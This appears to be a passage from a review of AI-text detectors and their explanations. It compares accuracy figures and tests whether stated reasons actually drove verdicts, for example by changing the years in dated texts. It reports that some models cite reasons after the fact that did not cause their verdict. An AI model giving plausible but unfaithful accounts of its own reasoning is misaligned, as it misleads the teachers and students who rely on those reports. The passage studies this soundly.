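TELL's lead in AUROC is statistically significant over 13 of the other detectors, but not over MAGE or Pangram-EditLens. Its lead of about five points in the last column is also uncertain. A 1% FPR allows only 25 false flags among the 2,500 human texts, so a few unusual texts could shift the threshold.

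The test texts weren't in TELL's training data, but they came from the same ten collections, which gives TELL an advantage over methods such as Fast-DetectGPT that don't train on labelled examples. On student essays, TELL's AUROC was 0.993 and Pangram-EditLens's was 0.997. Creo and Ranganath write that TELL doesn't fall substantially behind in any kind of text, but their figures show two exceptions. On short commonsense completions TELL reached 0.734 and MAGE 0.999, and on web text TELL reached 0.785 and the detector T5Sentinel 1.000.

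TELL's developers left out closed commercial detectors because outsiders can't inspect them, their results may change at any time, and they cost money to run. Their claim to outperform existing detectors therefore applies only to open ones. On Desai and colleagues' benchmarks, the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged almost no human ones. TELL misses more than a third of AI texts even when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of human ones. The two detectors were tested on different texts, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

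Some errors may have no explanation that a reader could use. When Creo and Ranganath looked through texts that TELL had misclassified, they often couldn't find any specific sign that a human or an AI had written them.

### Ranking TELL's reasons against those of experts

To assess TELL's reasons, Creo and Ranganath used 200 texts on which five human experts had each commented. TELL also commented on each text, and five LLMs each ranked the six comments by how convincing they were, without knowing which was TELL's. TELL's win rate is the percentage of the experts' comments that ranked below its own. It averaged 72.3%, equivalent to an average rank of about 2.4 out of six, while random ranking would give 50%. The win rates from the individual LLMs' rankings ranged from 66.3% to 78.3%.

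Only LLMs did the ranking, which Creo and Ranganath attribute to their budget. They are a poor substitute for human judges here, because TELL had already been trained to produce reasons that another LLM rated highly. The judges also weren't told who had written each text, so a persuasive reason for a wrong verdict could win. TELL's comments were about a quarter longer than the experts', which may also have helped.

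To stop the judges from favouring TELL's style, an LLM first rewrote the experts' comments to sound like TELL's. This may have made some comments worse. In the published example, an expert had noted that the text didn't refer to its professors as doctors. The rewrite changed "professors" to "instructors". A judge then ranked the comment last, objecting to claims about instructors or doctors that weren't in the passage.

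The 72.3% therefore shows only that LLMs judged TELL's reasons more convincing than the experts' rewritten ones, not that the reasons are more often right or more useful to people. Creo and Ranganath themselves warn that explanations can anchor users to a wrong verdict.

### READER puts the reasons first

For each annotation and for its overall verdict, TELL chooses "AI" or "human" before it writes the reason. The detector in *READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) writes a short rationale first, then gives its verdict. It is also far smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) compared with roughly 120 billion for TELL.

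READER learned its rationales from GPT-5. Su and colleagues collected human texts, including Reddit discussions, news and Yelp reviews, along with texts from eight LLMs. They asked GPT-5 to write a few sentences of reasoning about a text and then give a label. They kept an answer only if it followed the required format and the label was correct, which left 19,684 rationales. Training on these minimises the average of

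loss = −[log p(e | x) + log p(y | x, e)]

where x is the text, e is GPT-5's rationale and y is the correct label. The term with p(e | x) trains READER to produce the rationale from the text. The term with p(y | x, e) trains it to produce the label from the text and the rationale together. GRPO followed, on 77,103 texts that came with labels but no rationales, including texts that GPT-5 had labelled wrongly.

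Keeping only the rationales with correct labels doesn't guarantee that the reasons are correct. Suppose GPT-5 could identify the source of half the texts and guessed on the rest. It would label 75% correctly, and a third of the rationales kept would justify lucky guesses. These would look as orderly as the others, and READER would train on them all. The real share is unknown, but 75% accuracy seems a reasonable assumption, given how poorly similar models did in Su and colleagues' own tests.

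READER correctly classified 95.3% of 9,600 test texts, half of them written by humans. Su and colleagues compared it with 15 other detectors and gave each the threshold that worked best on the test texts themselves, which favors those detectors. With one threshold for all texts, BiScope did best at 83.5%, about 12 points behind READER. With a separate threshold for each kind of writing, ImBD did best at 92.0%, about 3 points behind. READER's lead therefore depends on how well operators can tune the other detectors.

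Su and colleagues also tested READER on texts unlike its training data. They had four other families of LLMs rewrite paragraphs from European Union laws, emails and customer complaints. They report that READER often kept its usual accuracy on new kinds of text, while many trained detectors did much worse.

READER has no threshold to set, which Su and colleagues present as an advantage. But without one, a school can't reduce false accusations by accepting more missed AI texts. If READER's errors fell equally on human and AI texts, its false positive rate would be about 4.7%. Among 1,000 essays, 50 of them by AI, it would then flag about 48 AI essays and 45 human ones. Nearly half of the accused students would be innocent, and READER would still produce a fluent explanation of why each of their essays was AI-written.

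Su and colleagues found that READER was more accurate when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't, both before and after GRPO. A language model generates one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so the reasons it writes can affect its verdict only if they come first.

### A prompt that asks for evidence

Desai and colleagues get similar explanations without training a model at all. They give a general-purpose model one text and a fixed prompt, with no web access or other texts to compare. The prompt asks who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose. The model first lists its observations, each with these fields:

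| Field | What the model must give | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A feature of the text, in one sentence | The story states its moral outright |
| Lean | Human or AI | AI |
| Strength | Low, medium or high | Medium |
| Quote | A passage copied exactly | "In the end, the flood taught them what mattered" |
| Why | Why the feature points that way | Models tend to spell out themes that people leave implied |

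It then weighs the evidence, lists the deciding factors, and estimates what share of the ideas and what share of the prose came from AI. Desai and colleagues count a share of 0.5 or more as AI.

A user can check the observation by searching the essay for the quote. The "medium" strength rating is harder to check because it is the model's judgment, not a count of how often people and models end stories this way. As with GPTZero's comparison tool, a professor could get a rough count for human writing by running the prompt on essays from before ChatGPT.

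The models associate hedged claims with AI prose, stated themes and morals with AI ideas, and precise factual detail with human ideas. Earlier studies of AI writing found the same patterns, which gives the models' reasons some outside support. In a comparison of explanations for 2,854 documents, different models mostly cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way. They agreed less often about which piece of evidence had decided the verdict, which is what an accused writer would most want to know. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the explanations, and Desai and colleagues checked its work against two human annotators.

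Asking for observations before the verdict improved some verdicts. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy at judging whether the ideas came from a person or AI rose by more than 10 points on texts in which AI had put a person's ideas into words. A plausible explanation is that these texts sound like AI throughout, so a model that answers quickly tends to credit AI with the ideas too. Listing observations makes the model consider details that probably came from a person.

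Explanations don't have to cost more than a score. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1.

### How prompted models caught up during 2026

In May 2026, the literary magazine *Granta* faced accusations that AI had written a story it had published, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and critics mocked the magazine as naive. The misconduct charge against the author did not stand. Desai and colleagues now argue that asking Claude was premature by only a few months.

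Su and colleagues' results from the same month seem to support the critics. They prompted five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and reported that READER beat such models by 20 to 40 percentage points. The prompted models would then have scored roughly 55% to 75% on a task where guessing gives 50%. But in December, Desai and colleagues found that the newest models matched Pangram.

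Most of the difference comes from the models themselves. Desai and colleagues gave the same prompt and the same 860 documents to 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026:

| Model | Released | Prose correct | Ideas correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 83% | 79% | 63% |
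| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

*Averages over the four combinations of human or AI prose and ideas.*

GPT-5.2 appears in both papers. Its 75% for prose is close to the top of the range that Su and colleagues' results imply, so the findings for this older model are roughly consistent despite the different texts and measures. Accuracy rose with general ability. Across 61 of the 72 models, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The prompt can't explain the improvement, because it was the same for all 72.

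Part of READER's lead may still come from its test texts. Many belong to the MAGE collection, which includes very short passages and the output of much older LLMs such as OPT-30B. Creo and Ranganath found that on commonsense completions, the detector trained on MAGE was almost perfect, while Pangram-EditLens did no better than guessing, which suggests that training on such texts can help a lot. Desai and colleagues' 24 collections don't include READER's test set, so even Claude Fable 5.2 might do worse than READER on it.

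The models that are catching up are also mostly closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model in the test, was about 11 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on prose and 18 behind on ideas. This matters to a school that doesn't want to send students' essays to an outside company. Creo and Ranganath's objections to closed detectors apply to closed general-purpose models too, since the company can change or withdraw them. If a student appeals a year later, the model that flagged her essay may no longer be available, but anyone with a copy of TELL's weights could still run it on the same text.

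## Whether the stated evidence is what drove the verdict

A student who appeals a flag will usually dispute the reasons shown with it, but this weakens the detector's verdict only if those reasons produced it.

Evidence is true if the text has the feature described, faithful if that feature is what moved the detector, and plausible if it convinces a reader. None of these properties guarantees the others. Suppose an essay loses its line breaks when a teacher pastes it into a detector, and the detector flags it only because it looks like a single block of text. Any of these reasons might appear beside the flag:

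| Stated reason | True of the essay? | Faithful to the detector? | Plausible to a reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is all one paragraph" | No | Yes | No |
| "It contains 14 commas" | Yes | No | No |
| "It cites a book that doesn't exist" | No | No | Yes |
| "It ends by stating its moral" | Yes | No | Yes |

*Invented examples. The essay has several paragraphs, 14 commas, a genuine source and a stated moral.*

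The remark about the moral is the most likely to mislead a careful teacher, because she can confirm that the last paragraph states a moral and conclude that the verdict was well founded. But the same essay would have passed if its line breaks had been intact.

A correct verdict can also come with false reasons. In one example from Su and colleagues, their detector READER correctly flagged a four-sentence review of cat food. One of its reasons was that the review praised the taste while emphasising convenience, but the review mentions neither.

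### When a user needs faithfulness

When a detector correctly points out a feature that is much more common in AI writing than in human writing, the observation is useful however the detector reached its verdict. A reader could ask the author about the swapped letters that TELL marked in one abstract, even if TELL had based its verdict on something else.

Once the user also relies on the verdict, it matters whether the stated evidence caused it. If a detector marks a bibliography as its evidence, a professor may reasonably discard the flag, but only if the bibliography caused it. If the body of the essay caused it, she has discarded a good flag because the explanation was wrong.

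Whether the stated evidence drove the verdict also affects how much a reader learns from it beyond the score. If swapped letters caused the flag, the score already reflects them, and a professor who counts them as a further reason counts them twice. If the detector ignored the letters, they come closer to being separate evidence.

### Tests of word scores

In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of explanations for AI-text detectors. They used 305 short answers by people and ChatGPT, and three detectors: two classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa, and DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT. They explained the verdicts with SHAP and LIME, which score words, and Anchor, which produces if-then rules. These detectors are now old, so the results are a baseline rather than a guide to current products.

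Nobody knows exactly which words a neural detector used, so the researchers built texts where they could make a good guess. In the "pointing game", they mixed sentences from human and ChatGPT answers into hybrid documents and ran the detector on each. If it called a hybrid "AI", the word with the highest score should come from a ChatGPT sentence. They measured how often the source of the top word matched the verdict.

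Three other tests measured stability. The researchers generated five explanations of the same verdict and compared them. They also replaced one word with text from a small language model, kept only versions that got the same verdict, and checked whether the explanation of the remaining words stayed similar. Finally, they cut words from the end of a text and had another model write a new ending, repeating this until the verdict flipped. Since the opening hadn't changed, a good explanation should give more weight to the new ending.

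| Test | SHAP | LIME | Anchor | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.692 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.565 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.695 | 0.136 | 0.160 | −0.167 |
| Agreement after a small edit | 0.596 | 0.394 | 0.210 | −0.139 |
| New ending gets more weight | 0.774 | 0.587 | 0.289 | 0.498 |

*Averages over the three detectors. The agreement rows use Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance.*

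SHAP did best on every test, and LIME did no better than random scores in the pointing game. Random scores reach 0.565 there rather than 0.5, probably because hybrids labeled "AI" tend to contain more ChatGPT text, which makes a random word more likely to come from ChatGPT. The pointing game assumes that an "AI" verdict comes from the ChatGPT sentences. If a detector instead reacts to the abrupt jumps between unrelated sentences, a faithful explanation could lose points. Schoenegger and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for detectors that are usually right.

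LIME's explanations agree poorly across runs because it tests a different random set of altered texts each time. A student who appeals could therefore get a new list of suspicious words even though neither her essay nor the detector has changed. The version of SHAP in the study gives identical results on every run for the two RoBERTa detectors, so its average agreement of 0.695 across the three detectors implies only about 0.09 for DetectGPT, whose own scores vary between runs. A stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful, since a tool that always highlighted the first ten words would be perfectly stable.

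The researchers also tested this more directly by masking the words that each method ranked highest and running the detector again. Masking SHAP's top ten words overturned 50.4% of the correct verdicts, and masking LIME's overturned 46.9%, while masking ten random words overturned 51.2%. The texts were only 50 to 150 words long, so the detectors may have reacted to the gaps themselves, as Schoenegger and colleagues had warned. To measure how important words are, a test that removes them needs to keep the text natural.

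### Faithful explanations of wrong verdicts

When NotAI.AI has an LLM put its SHAP values into sentences, errors can enter at that step too. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues checked 500 of these written explanations with two other LLMs. An explanation passed if it met five conditions:

- It gave the right direction for each feature.
- It gave the right values.
- Its summary agreed with the verdict.
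- It made no unsupported claims.
- It didn't claim to know who wrote the text.

The model from Google's Gemma family passed 98.6% of the explanations. The Qwen model passed 94.5% of the 454 for which it gave a readable answer. On those 454, the two judges agreed 93.8% of the time, which sounds high, but judges who pass nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

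κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two judges would agree about 93.1% of the time by chance, so κ is only 0.103, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The published figures imply that Qwen failed 25 of the shared explanations and Gemma failed seven, with only two failed by both. The judges therefore agree that errors are rare but mostly disagree about which explanations contain them. A Gemma model also wrote the explanations, so the more lenient judge was checking the output of a closely related model.

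Even a perfect result would show only that the sentences match the numbers. A faithful explanation of a false flag would accurately list the features that led to the mistake. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues say they measured fidelity to the detector's evidence, not whether its predictions were right. The explanation is also limited to the features. It can faithfully include the fact that the neural detector's score raised the probability, but not why that score was high.

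### Reasons written to convince

SHAP values are calculated from the detector, but written reasons need not have any such connection to the verdict. Creo and Ranganath trained TELL partly by rewarding reasons that another LLM rated as credible, and no part of the reward depended on whether a reason had influenced the verdict. Suppose TELL reacted to an essay's formatting. A reason that mentioned the formatting would probably get a low credibility rating, while a remark about a contradiction in the second paragraph would get a high one. Training would then favour the remark about the contradiction, even if the contradiction had not affected the verdict. TELL's reasons may still be faithful, but nothing in its training encourages this.

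There is a stronger case that READER's stated reasons drove its verdict, because they come before it. Su and colleagues ran two checks on how closely the reasons and verdict match. In every case they examined, the label in the reasons matched the final verdict. This is unsurprising because the reasons typically end with words such as "I judge it HUMAN".

In the other, harder check, the researchers removed the words "AI" and "human" from the reasons and trained a simple classifier to predict READER's verdict from what remained. The classifier predicted the verdict correctly 99.8% of the time overall and 97.8% of the time when the verdict was wrong, so the reasons supported the mistaken verdicts almost as consistently as the correct ones.

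Su and colleagues fairly describe these results as evidence of alignment, but the results don't show that the reasons caused the verdict. READER could lean towards a label as soon as it has read the text and then write reasons to fit it, and the classifier would do just as well. READER is more accurate when it reasons before giving a verdict, which suggests that writing the reasons affects the verdict. But the gain could come from having more steps to process the text, regardless of which reasons it writes.

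### The same feature under opposite verdicts

Users can test a stated reason without access to the detector's workings by checking whether the same feature also appears in explanations of the opposite verdict. READER labeled a casually worded film review AI, citing its conversational tone and colloquialisms. It labeled a short story about a man's holiday in Florida human, citing its "colloquial" sentences. Both verdicts were correct, but colloquial language can't explain the difference between them. GPT-5.2 labeled the same story AI. Like READER, it noted the very simple sentences, but it attributed them to a template rather than a person's casual writing.

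Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, looked for such patterns on a larger scale. They had 15 general-purpose LLMs judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 texts written by the same LLMs, and explain each verdict. For example, DeepSeek-V3 took the detail and coherence of a GPT-3.5 answer about medical malpractice as signs of a human writer, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro took the same answer's predictable transitions and even tone as signs of AI.

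They also counted how often certain kinds of feature came up in explanations for AI-written texts:

| Model and feature | When it correctly said "AI" | When it wrongly said "human" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, structure | 91.4% | 33.3% |
| Mixtral, coherence | 83.3% | 85.6% |

Mixtral mentioned coherence about equally often under either verdict, so a text's coherence probably didn't decide which one it gave. GPT-4o's remarks about structure do vary with its verdicts, but the count can't show whether the structure led it to say "AI" or whether it mentioned structure because it had already chosen that answer. Yuan and colleagues warn that such explanations may be justifications after the fact. The method also only searches explanations for set words, so it can't measure what the texts themselves contain.

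These examples come mostly from older or smaller models, but a more accurate model can still give the wrong reason for a right answer.

### How far the newest models agree on reasons

Desai and colleagues compared explanations by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, two at a time. Opus 5.5, as the judge, first matched observations that made the same point, without seeing the verdicts or whether each observation pointed to a person or to AI. The overlap between two explanations is

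F1 = 2G / (2G + U)

where G is the number of points that both make and U is the number that only one makes. If two explanations share four points and have three others between them, the overlap is 8/11, or 0.73. The same kind of formula gives the overlap in the factors that each model called decisive.

| Measure of agreement | Who wrote the prose | Who supplied the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 0.96–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 |
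| Overlap in evidence | 0.74–0.81 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Shared evidence read the same way | 0.84–0.88 | 0.63–0.76 |
| Overlap in decisive factors | 0.63–0.68 | 0.54–0.64 |

*Ranges over the three pairs of models, on about 2,850 documents.*

Agreement on the decisive factors was lowest for the ideas in fully AI-written texts, at 0.46 between Argon and Sol. A writer who asked two of these models for the main reason behind a flag could easily get two different answers. Two people checked the judge's matching on 32 and 24 documents and mostly agreed with it. But they saw its matches before giving their own opinions, which makes agreement more likely.

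High overlap between the models' explanations wouldn't prove that the explanations are faithful. The models have probably learned similar generalizations about how AI writes, and they could all repeat those regardless of what determined their verdicts. Low overlap wouldn't prove the explanations unfaithful either, because two models can reach the same verdict from different evidence and both report that evidence correctly. Separating these possibilities requires changing the text and checking whether the verdicts change.

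### The date test

Desai and colleagues did this for one kind of reason. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was older than LLMs. This argument seems to mislead the model when an LLM has rewritten a person's text. On such texts, its accuracy in judging who wrote the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it argued this way. The likely explanation is that an LLM polishing an article from 2015 will usually leave the dates alone, so an old date is decent evidence that a person supplied the ideas but poor evidence about who wrote the final wording.

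If the date had caused these mistakes, changing it should change the verdicts. The researchers took 190 documents that mention a year, replaced every year with 2026 and reran four models. They also ran the models twice on the unchanged documents to see how many verdicts would change anyway.

| Model | Ideas: years changed | Ideas: plain rerun | Prose: years changed | Prose: plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
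| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

*Number of verdicts, out of 190, that differed between the two runs.*

Changing the years affected Opus 5.5's verdicts no more than rerunning it did. Opus 5.5 most likely reached its verdict first and then cited the date to support it, which would make the date true and plausible evidence but not a faithful account of what drove the verdict. A claim that a text is older than LLMs supports the verdict "human", so Opus 5.5 would mostly make it about AI-written texts it had already mistaken for human writing. Its accuracy on those texts would then be low even if the date had no effect.

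The test doesn't quite settle the matter. It covers all 190 dated documents, but Opus 5.5 may have used the date argument on only a few, so an effect on those few would be hard to see in the overall result. Changing the years also leaves in place other clues to a text's age, such as the names of politicians or products, so Opus 5.5 might have relied on its general impression of when the text was written and cited the year as the simplest sign of it.

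DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, had been using the dates. With the new years, 29 of its verdicts on ideas switched to "AI" and one switched to "human", and its accuracy on ideas fell from 84.7% to 69.5%. The same sentence about an old date could therefore be faithful in an explanation by DeepSeek and unfaithful in one by Opus 5.5, and a reader couldn't tell which from the wording.

### Removing the cited feature and running the detector again

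The date test can serve as a model for testing other reasons. To find out whether a particular reason influenced a verdict, a tester could:

1. Rewrite the text so that the cited feature disappears and as little else as possible changes.
2. Make other copies with edits of about the same size to features that the detector didn't cite.
3. Run the detector several times on each version and on the original.

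The effect of the cited feature is then

effect = average score after the other edits − average score after removing the feature

Suppose an essay scores 0.90, and the detector's main reason is that its ending states the moral outright. Editing other passages lowers the score to 0.88 on average, while rewriting the ending lowers it to 0.60. If repeated runs on the original vary by only 0.03, that difference of 0.28 suggests the stated reason probably did drive the score. If rewriting the ending had lowered the score only to 0.87, the moral would have contributed almost nothing, even though it was obvious in the text.

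Making these edits by deleting words would leave gaps, the same problem that affected the masking test. An LLM rewrite may add AI prose, so the same LLM should make the other edits too, or a person should make all of them. Removing one cited feature may also leave the verdict unchanged even if the detector relied on it. For example, if an essay has five strong signs of AI and any two are enough for a flag, removing one won't reverse the verdict. The tester should therefore check the score as well as the verdict, and remove the cited features together as well as one at a time.

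A test of this kind, with 20 runs on a text of ordinary length, costs about half a dollar at the standard price that Desai and colleagues give for GPT-6.1 Sol. The parliamentary detector by Suvanto and colleagues doesn't need such a test, because its display shows the whole calculation.

If a detector gives its reasons before its verdict, a tester could also keep the text the same and change the reasons. For example, the tester could give READER a human-written story with reasons that point to AI but don't state the label, then have it complete the verdict. If READER usually followed the new reasons, the reasons would have a real effect on the verdict. If it usually kept its original answer, the reasons users see would have little to do with how it decides.

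## Whether evidence helps people judge better

A detector could report exactly why it flagged an essay and still leave a professor no better at deciding whether the flag is right. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls the missing quality utility: an explanation has it if it helps users achieve their goal. Only experiments with people can measure utility directly, and researchers have set their participants three different tasks. Suppose a detector flags an essay that a student wrote herself, because its line breaks are missing:

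| Participant's task | Right answer for this essay |
|---|---|
| Say who wrote the text | "A person" |
| Predict the detector's verdict | "AI" |
| Say whether the detector's verdict is correct | "No" |

The case for evidence-based detectors depends on whether people can recognise when the detector is wrong. Someone could learn to predict a detector's output perfectly without recognising any of its mistakes.

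### Spotting AI text with GLTR

Gehrmann and colleagues tested GLTR, which colours words by how predictable they are, on 35 students in a university class on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours, had a short tutorial, and then judged five more with the colours, under a 90-second time limit. Each set had two texts by GPT-2, one by a *Washington Post* system that wrote up sports and election results, and two *New York Times* articles.

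The students' accuracy rose from 54.2% unaided to 72.3% when they were shown the evidence. Three of every five texts were generated, so calling every text fake would have scored 60%, which is better than the students did unaided. Without help, they trusted 68.6% of the *Washington Post* system's texts.

Gehrmann and colleagues say the students improved without prior training, but these students were already studying the subject and had just had the tutorial. The coloured round also always came second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Differences between the texts probably don't explain it, because the researchers randomised which texts each student saw in each round.

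GLTR gives no verdict, so the students had to judge from the colours themselves, and they were usually right. The colours helped because the generators of 2019 kept to highly predictable words. The word ranks behind the colours have since become less reliable, and a student who trusted them today could judge less accurately than without GLTR.

### Predicting the detector

Schoenegger and colleagues studied the second task with 36 computer science students, from undergraduates to PhD candidates. Each participant went through four steps:

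1. They looked at a detector's verdicts on one set of documents, without explanations.
2. They predicted its verdicts on a second set.
3. They saw explanations of its verdicts on the first set.
4. They predicted its verdicts on the second set again.

Each participant saw explanations from only one method: LIME, SHAP or Anchor.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value | Usefulness rating |
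|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.4 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 | 2.5 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 | 2.9 |

*The rating averages three questions on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.*

Participants liked LIME's explanations best, but only those explanations made them significantly worse at the task. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that length played a part, since LIME showed ten words while SHAP scored every word in the text. A list of ten words looks like a clear answer, but LIME had done no better than random scores at identifying the sentences behind a verdict, so participants may have learned rules that the detector didn't follow.

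The study split 36 people between three methods, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from SHAP or Anchor. Schoenegger and colleagues still advise against showing such explanations to untrained users. Their participants were computer scientists, who are probably better prepared for these explanations than most teachers are.

Being able to predict a detector's output helps users catch its mistakes only if they also have other relevant knowledge. In the example above, a professor who has learned that the detector reacts to missing line breaks can dismiss the flag only because she also knows that pasting removes line breaks from human essays.

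### Telling right verdicts from wrong ones

Koike and colleagues tested the third task directly, using verdicts and evidence from their own detector, ExaGPT, and three rivals. For each detector, they divided 96 verdicts, half of them wrong, among a master's student, a PhD student and two researchers. All four worked in language processing, and none was an author of the paper.

| Detector | Evidence shown | Correct judgments | Share | 95% interval |
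|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExaGPT | Similar passages | 59 | 61.5% | 52–71% |
| LR-GLTR | Word ranks | 55 | 57.3% | 47–67% |
| DNA-GPT | Overlaps with regenerated text | 51 | 53.1% | 43–63% |
| RoBERTa | SHAP word scores | 46 | 47.9% | 38–58% |

*The counts follow from the published percentages.*

The intervals come from the usual approximation for a share p of n judgments:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

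For ExaGPT this gives 61.5% ± 9.7 points. The interval lies just above 50%, so the four people probably did better than guessing. This result doesn't establish that ExaGPT's evidence is better than the other detectors'. Its lead over word ranks is four judgments out of 96, and a gap as large as its lead over SHAP would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two were equally helpful. These calculations also overstate the precision, because they treat the 96 judgments as independent when they come from only four people. Confirming a difference as small as the one between ExaGPT and word ranks would take over 2,000 judgments per detector.

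Koike and colleagues also had no group that saw only a score, so their results compare kinds of evidence but can't show how much any of them adds to a score alone. The wrong verdicts differed between detectors too, and some may simply be easier to notice.

In the earlier set of 1,000 essays, a detector with TELL's error rates made about 32 correct flags and 9.5 wrong ones. If a professor looked at the evidence and judged both kinds of flag correctly 61.5% of the time, she would clear about six of the wrongly flagged students, but also about 12 who had used AI. Of the flags she upheld, 84% would be right, compared with 77% of all flags before her review.

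With a more accurate detector, the same professor would dismiss many more correct flags for each false one caught. In the earlier example with Gemini 4 Carbon, which made about 485 correct flags and one false one, the professor would dismiss 187 correct flags for a 61.5% chance of clearing the one student wrongly flagged. In practice, a reader who knows that errors are rare will doubt fewer flags, but she will also miss more of the errors. Half the verdicts that Koike and colleagues' participants judged were wrong, an error rate no school would tolerate from a detector.

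The best detectors would also be hard to test this way, because they make so few mistakes on ordinary text. At Pangram's claimed rate of one in 24,000, researchers would have to check more than a million human documents to find 48 that it wrongly flagged as AI. The news articles on which Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon disagreed would be a poor substitute, because nobody knows for certain whether people or AI wrote them. A workable test would probably use writing of known origin that detectors handle badly, such as mathematical proofs or polished drafts.

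### Liking the evidence

Chen and colleagues asked ten people to compare IPAD, which shows a guessed prompt and a regenerated text, with three online detectors. They looked at one article written by a person and one written by AI, then rated IPAD from 1 to 5. All ten gave it a 4 or 5 for transparency, nine gave it at least a 4 for trust, and all ten gave it a 5 for how easily they could follow and check its steps. Some worried about the energy it takes to run three language models for one verdict.

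The study didn't measure whether seeing the evidence made people's judgments more accurate. Chen and colleagues present the higher trust as a benefit, but trust helps only if it rises more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. LIME's users also gave it the best ratings, even though their predictions got worse.

TELL has not been tested with human readers. Only other LLMs have evaluated the reasons it gives, so it is unclear whether those reasons would help a professor.

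### Learning to spot AI text

Creo and Ranganath hope that TELL's explanations will also teach users what AI writing looks like, so that they can eventually detect it themselves. People can learn this skill.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and judge whether a human or an AI wrote each one. The first batch had 30 human articles and 30 that GPT-4o wrote on the same topics. Four readers who rarely or never used LLMs for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

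A fifth reader, who edited LLM text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who all did well. Together the five experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles in the batch and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, without any training or feedback from the researchers.

The experts then read four more batches, which included text by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, some of it reworked to evade detection. A majority vote of the five experts misjudged only one of the 300 articles. It wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, so its true false positive rate is probably below 2%.

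Individual experts were much less dependable. One caught 16.7% of o1-pro's articles and none of those reworked to seem human. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Across all five batches, the average expert wrongly flagged 5.6% of human articles. These individual results matter because a professor usually reads an essay alone. At the study's rate of $2 per reader, five readers would cost $10 per essay, while GPT-6.1 Sol costs less than three cents.

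All the AI articles came from 2024 models. The experts' confidence dropped when o1-pro appeared partway through the study. It is an open question whether experienced readers can still recognise the output of the strongest models of late 2026.

Russell and colleagues found that the two groups gave different reasons for their judgments. Inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words LLMs overused. Inexperienced readers also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led them to accuse many human writers. A detector that cited neutral tone and elevated vocabulary as its reasons would therefore sound convincing to the readers least able to assess them.

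Feedback can correct such beliefs. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers, mostly students, pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, a person had written one passage and GPT-4o the other, both as continuations of the same text. Some participants learned the right answer after each of the 17 pairs, while the others learned their results only at the end.

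Participants who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Only the group with feedback became more accurate over the session. Without feedback, participants who were most confident were right less than half the time. One reason may be that they tended to assume the more readable passage was written by a human, a habit that was weaker in the group with feedback.

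These participants improved after seeing only the correct answers, without explanations. Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier study that compared three kinds of brief instruction and found that only training with examples significantly improved performance.

TELL's users would learn under different conditions, because they would see its verdict but not whether a person or an AI actually wrote the text. If TELL wrongly flags a student's essay and cites the essay's tidy conclusion as evidence, a professor who learns from that explanation will look for tidy conclusions in the next essay. She could avoid this by running TELL on texts whose origin she knows and checking which of its reasons accompany correct verdicts.

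### When explanations make mistakes easier to accept

Evidence could also increase overreliance, where people accept a system's verdict even though it is wrong. A fluent reason can reassure people enough that they stop checking. Most research on overreliance concerns other tasks, and how well it applies to AI-text detection depends on what people had to check in those tasks.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional LLM called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

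| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
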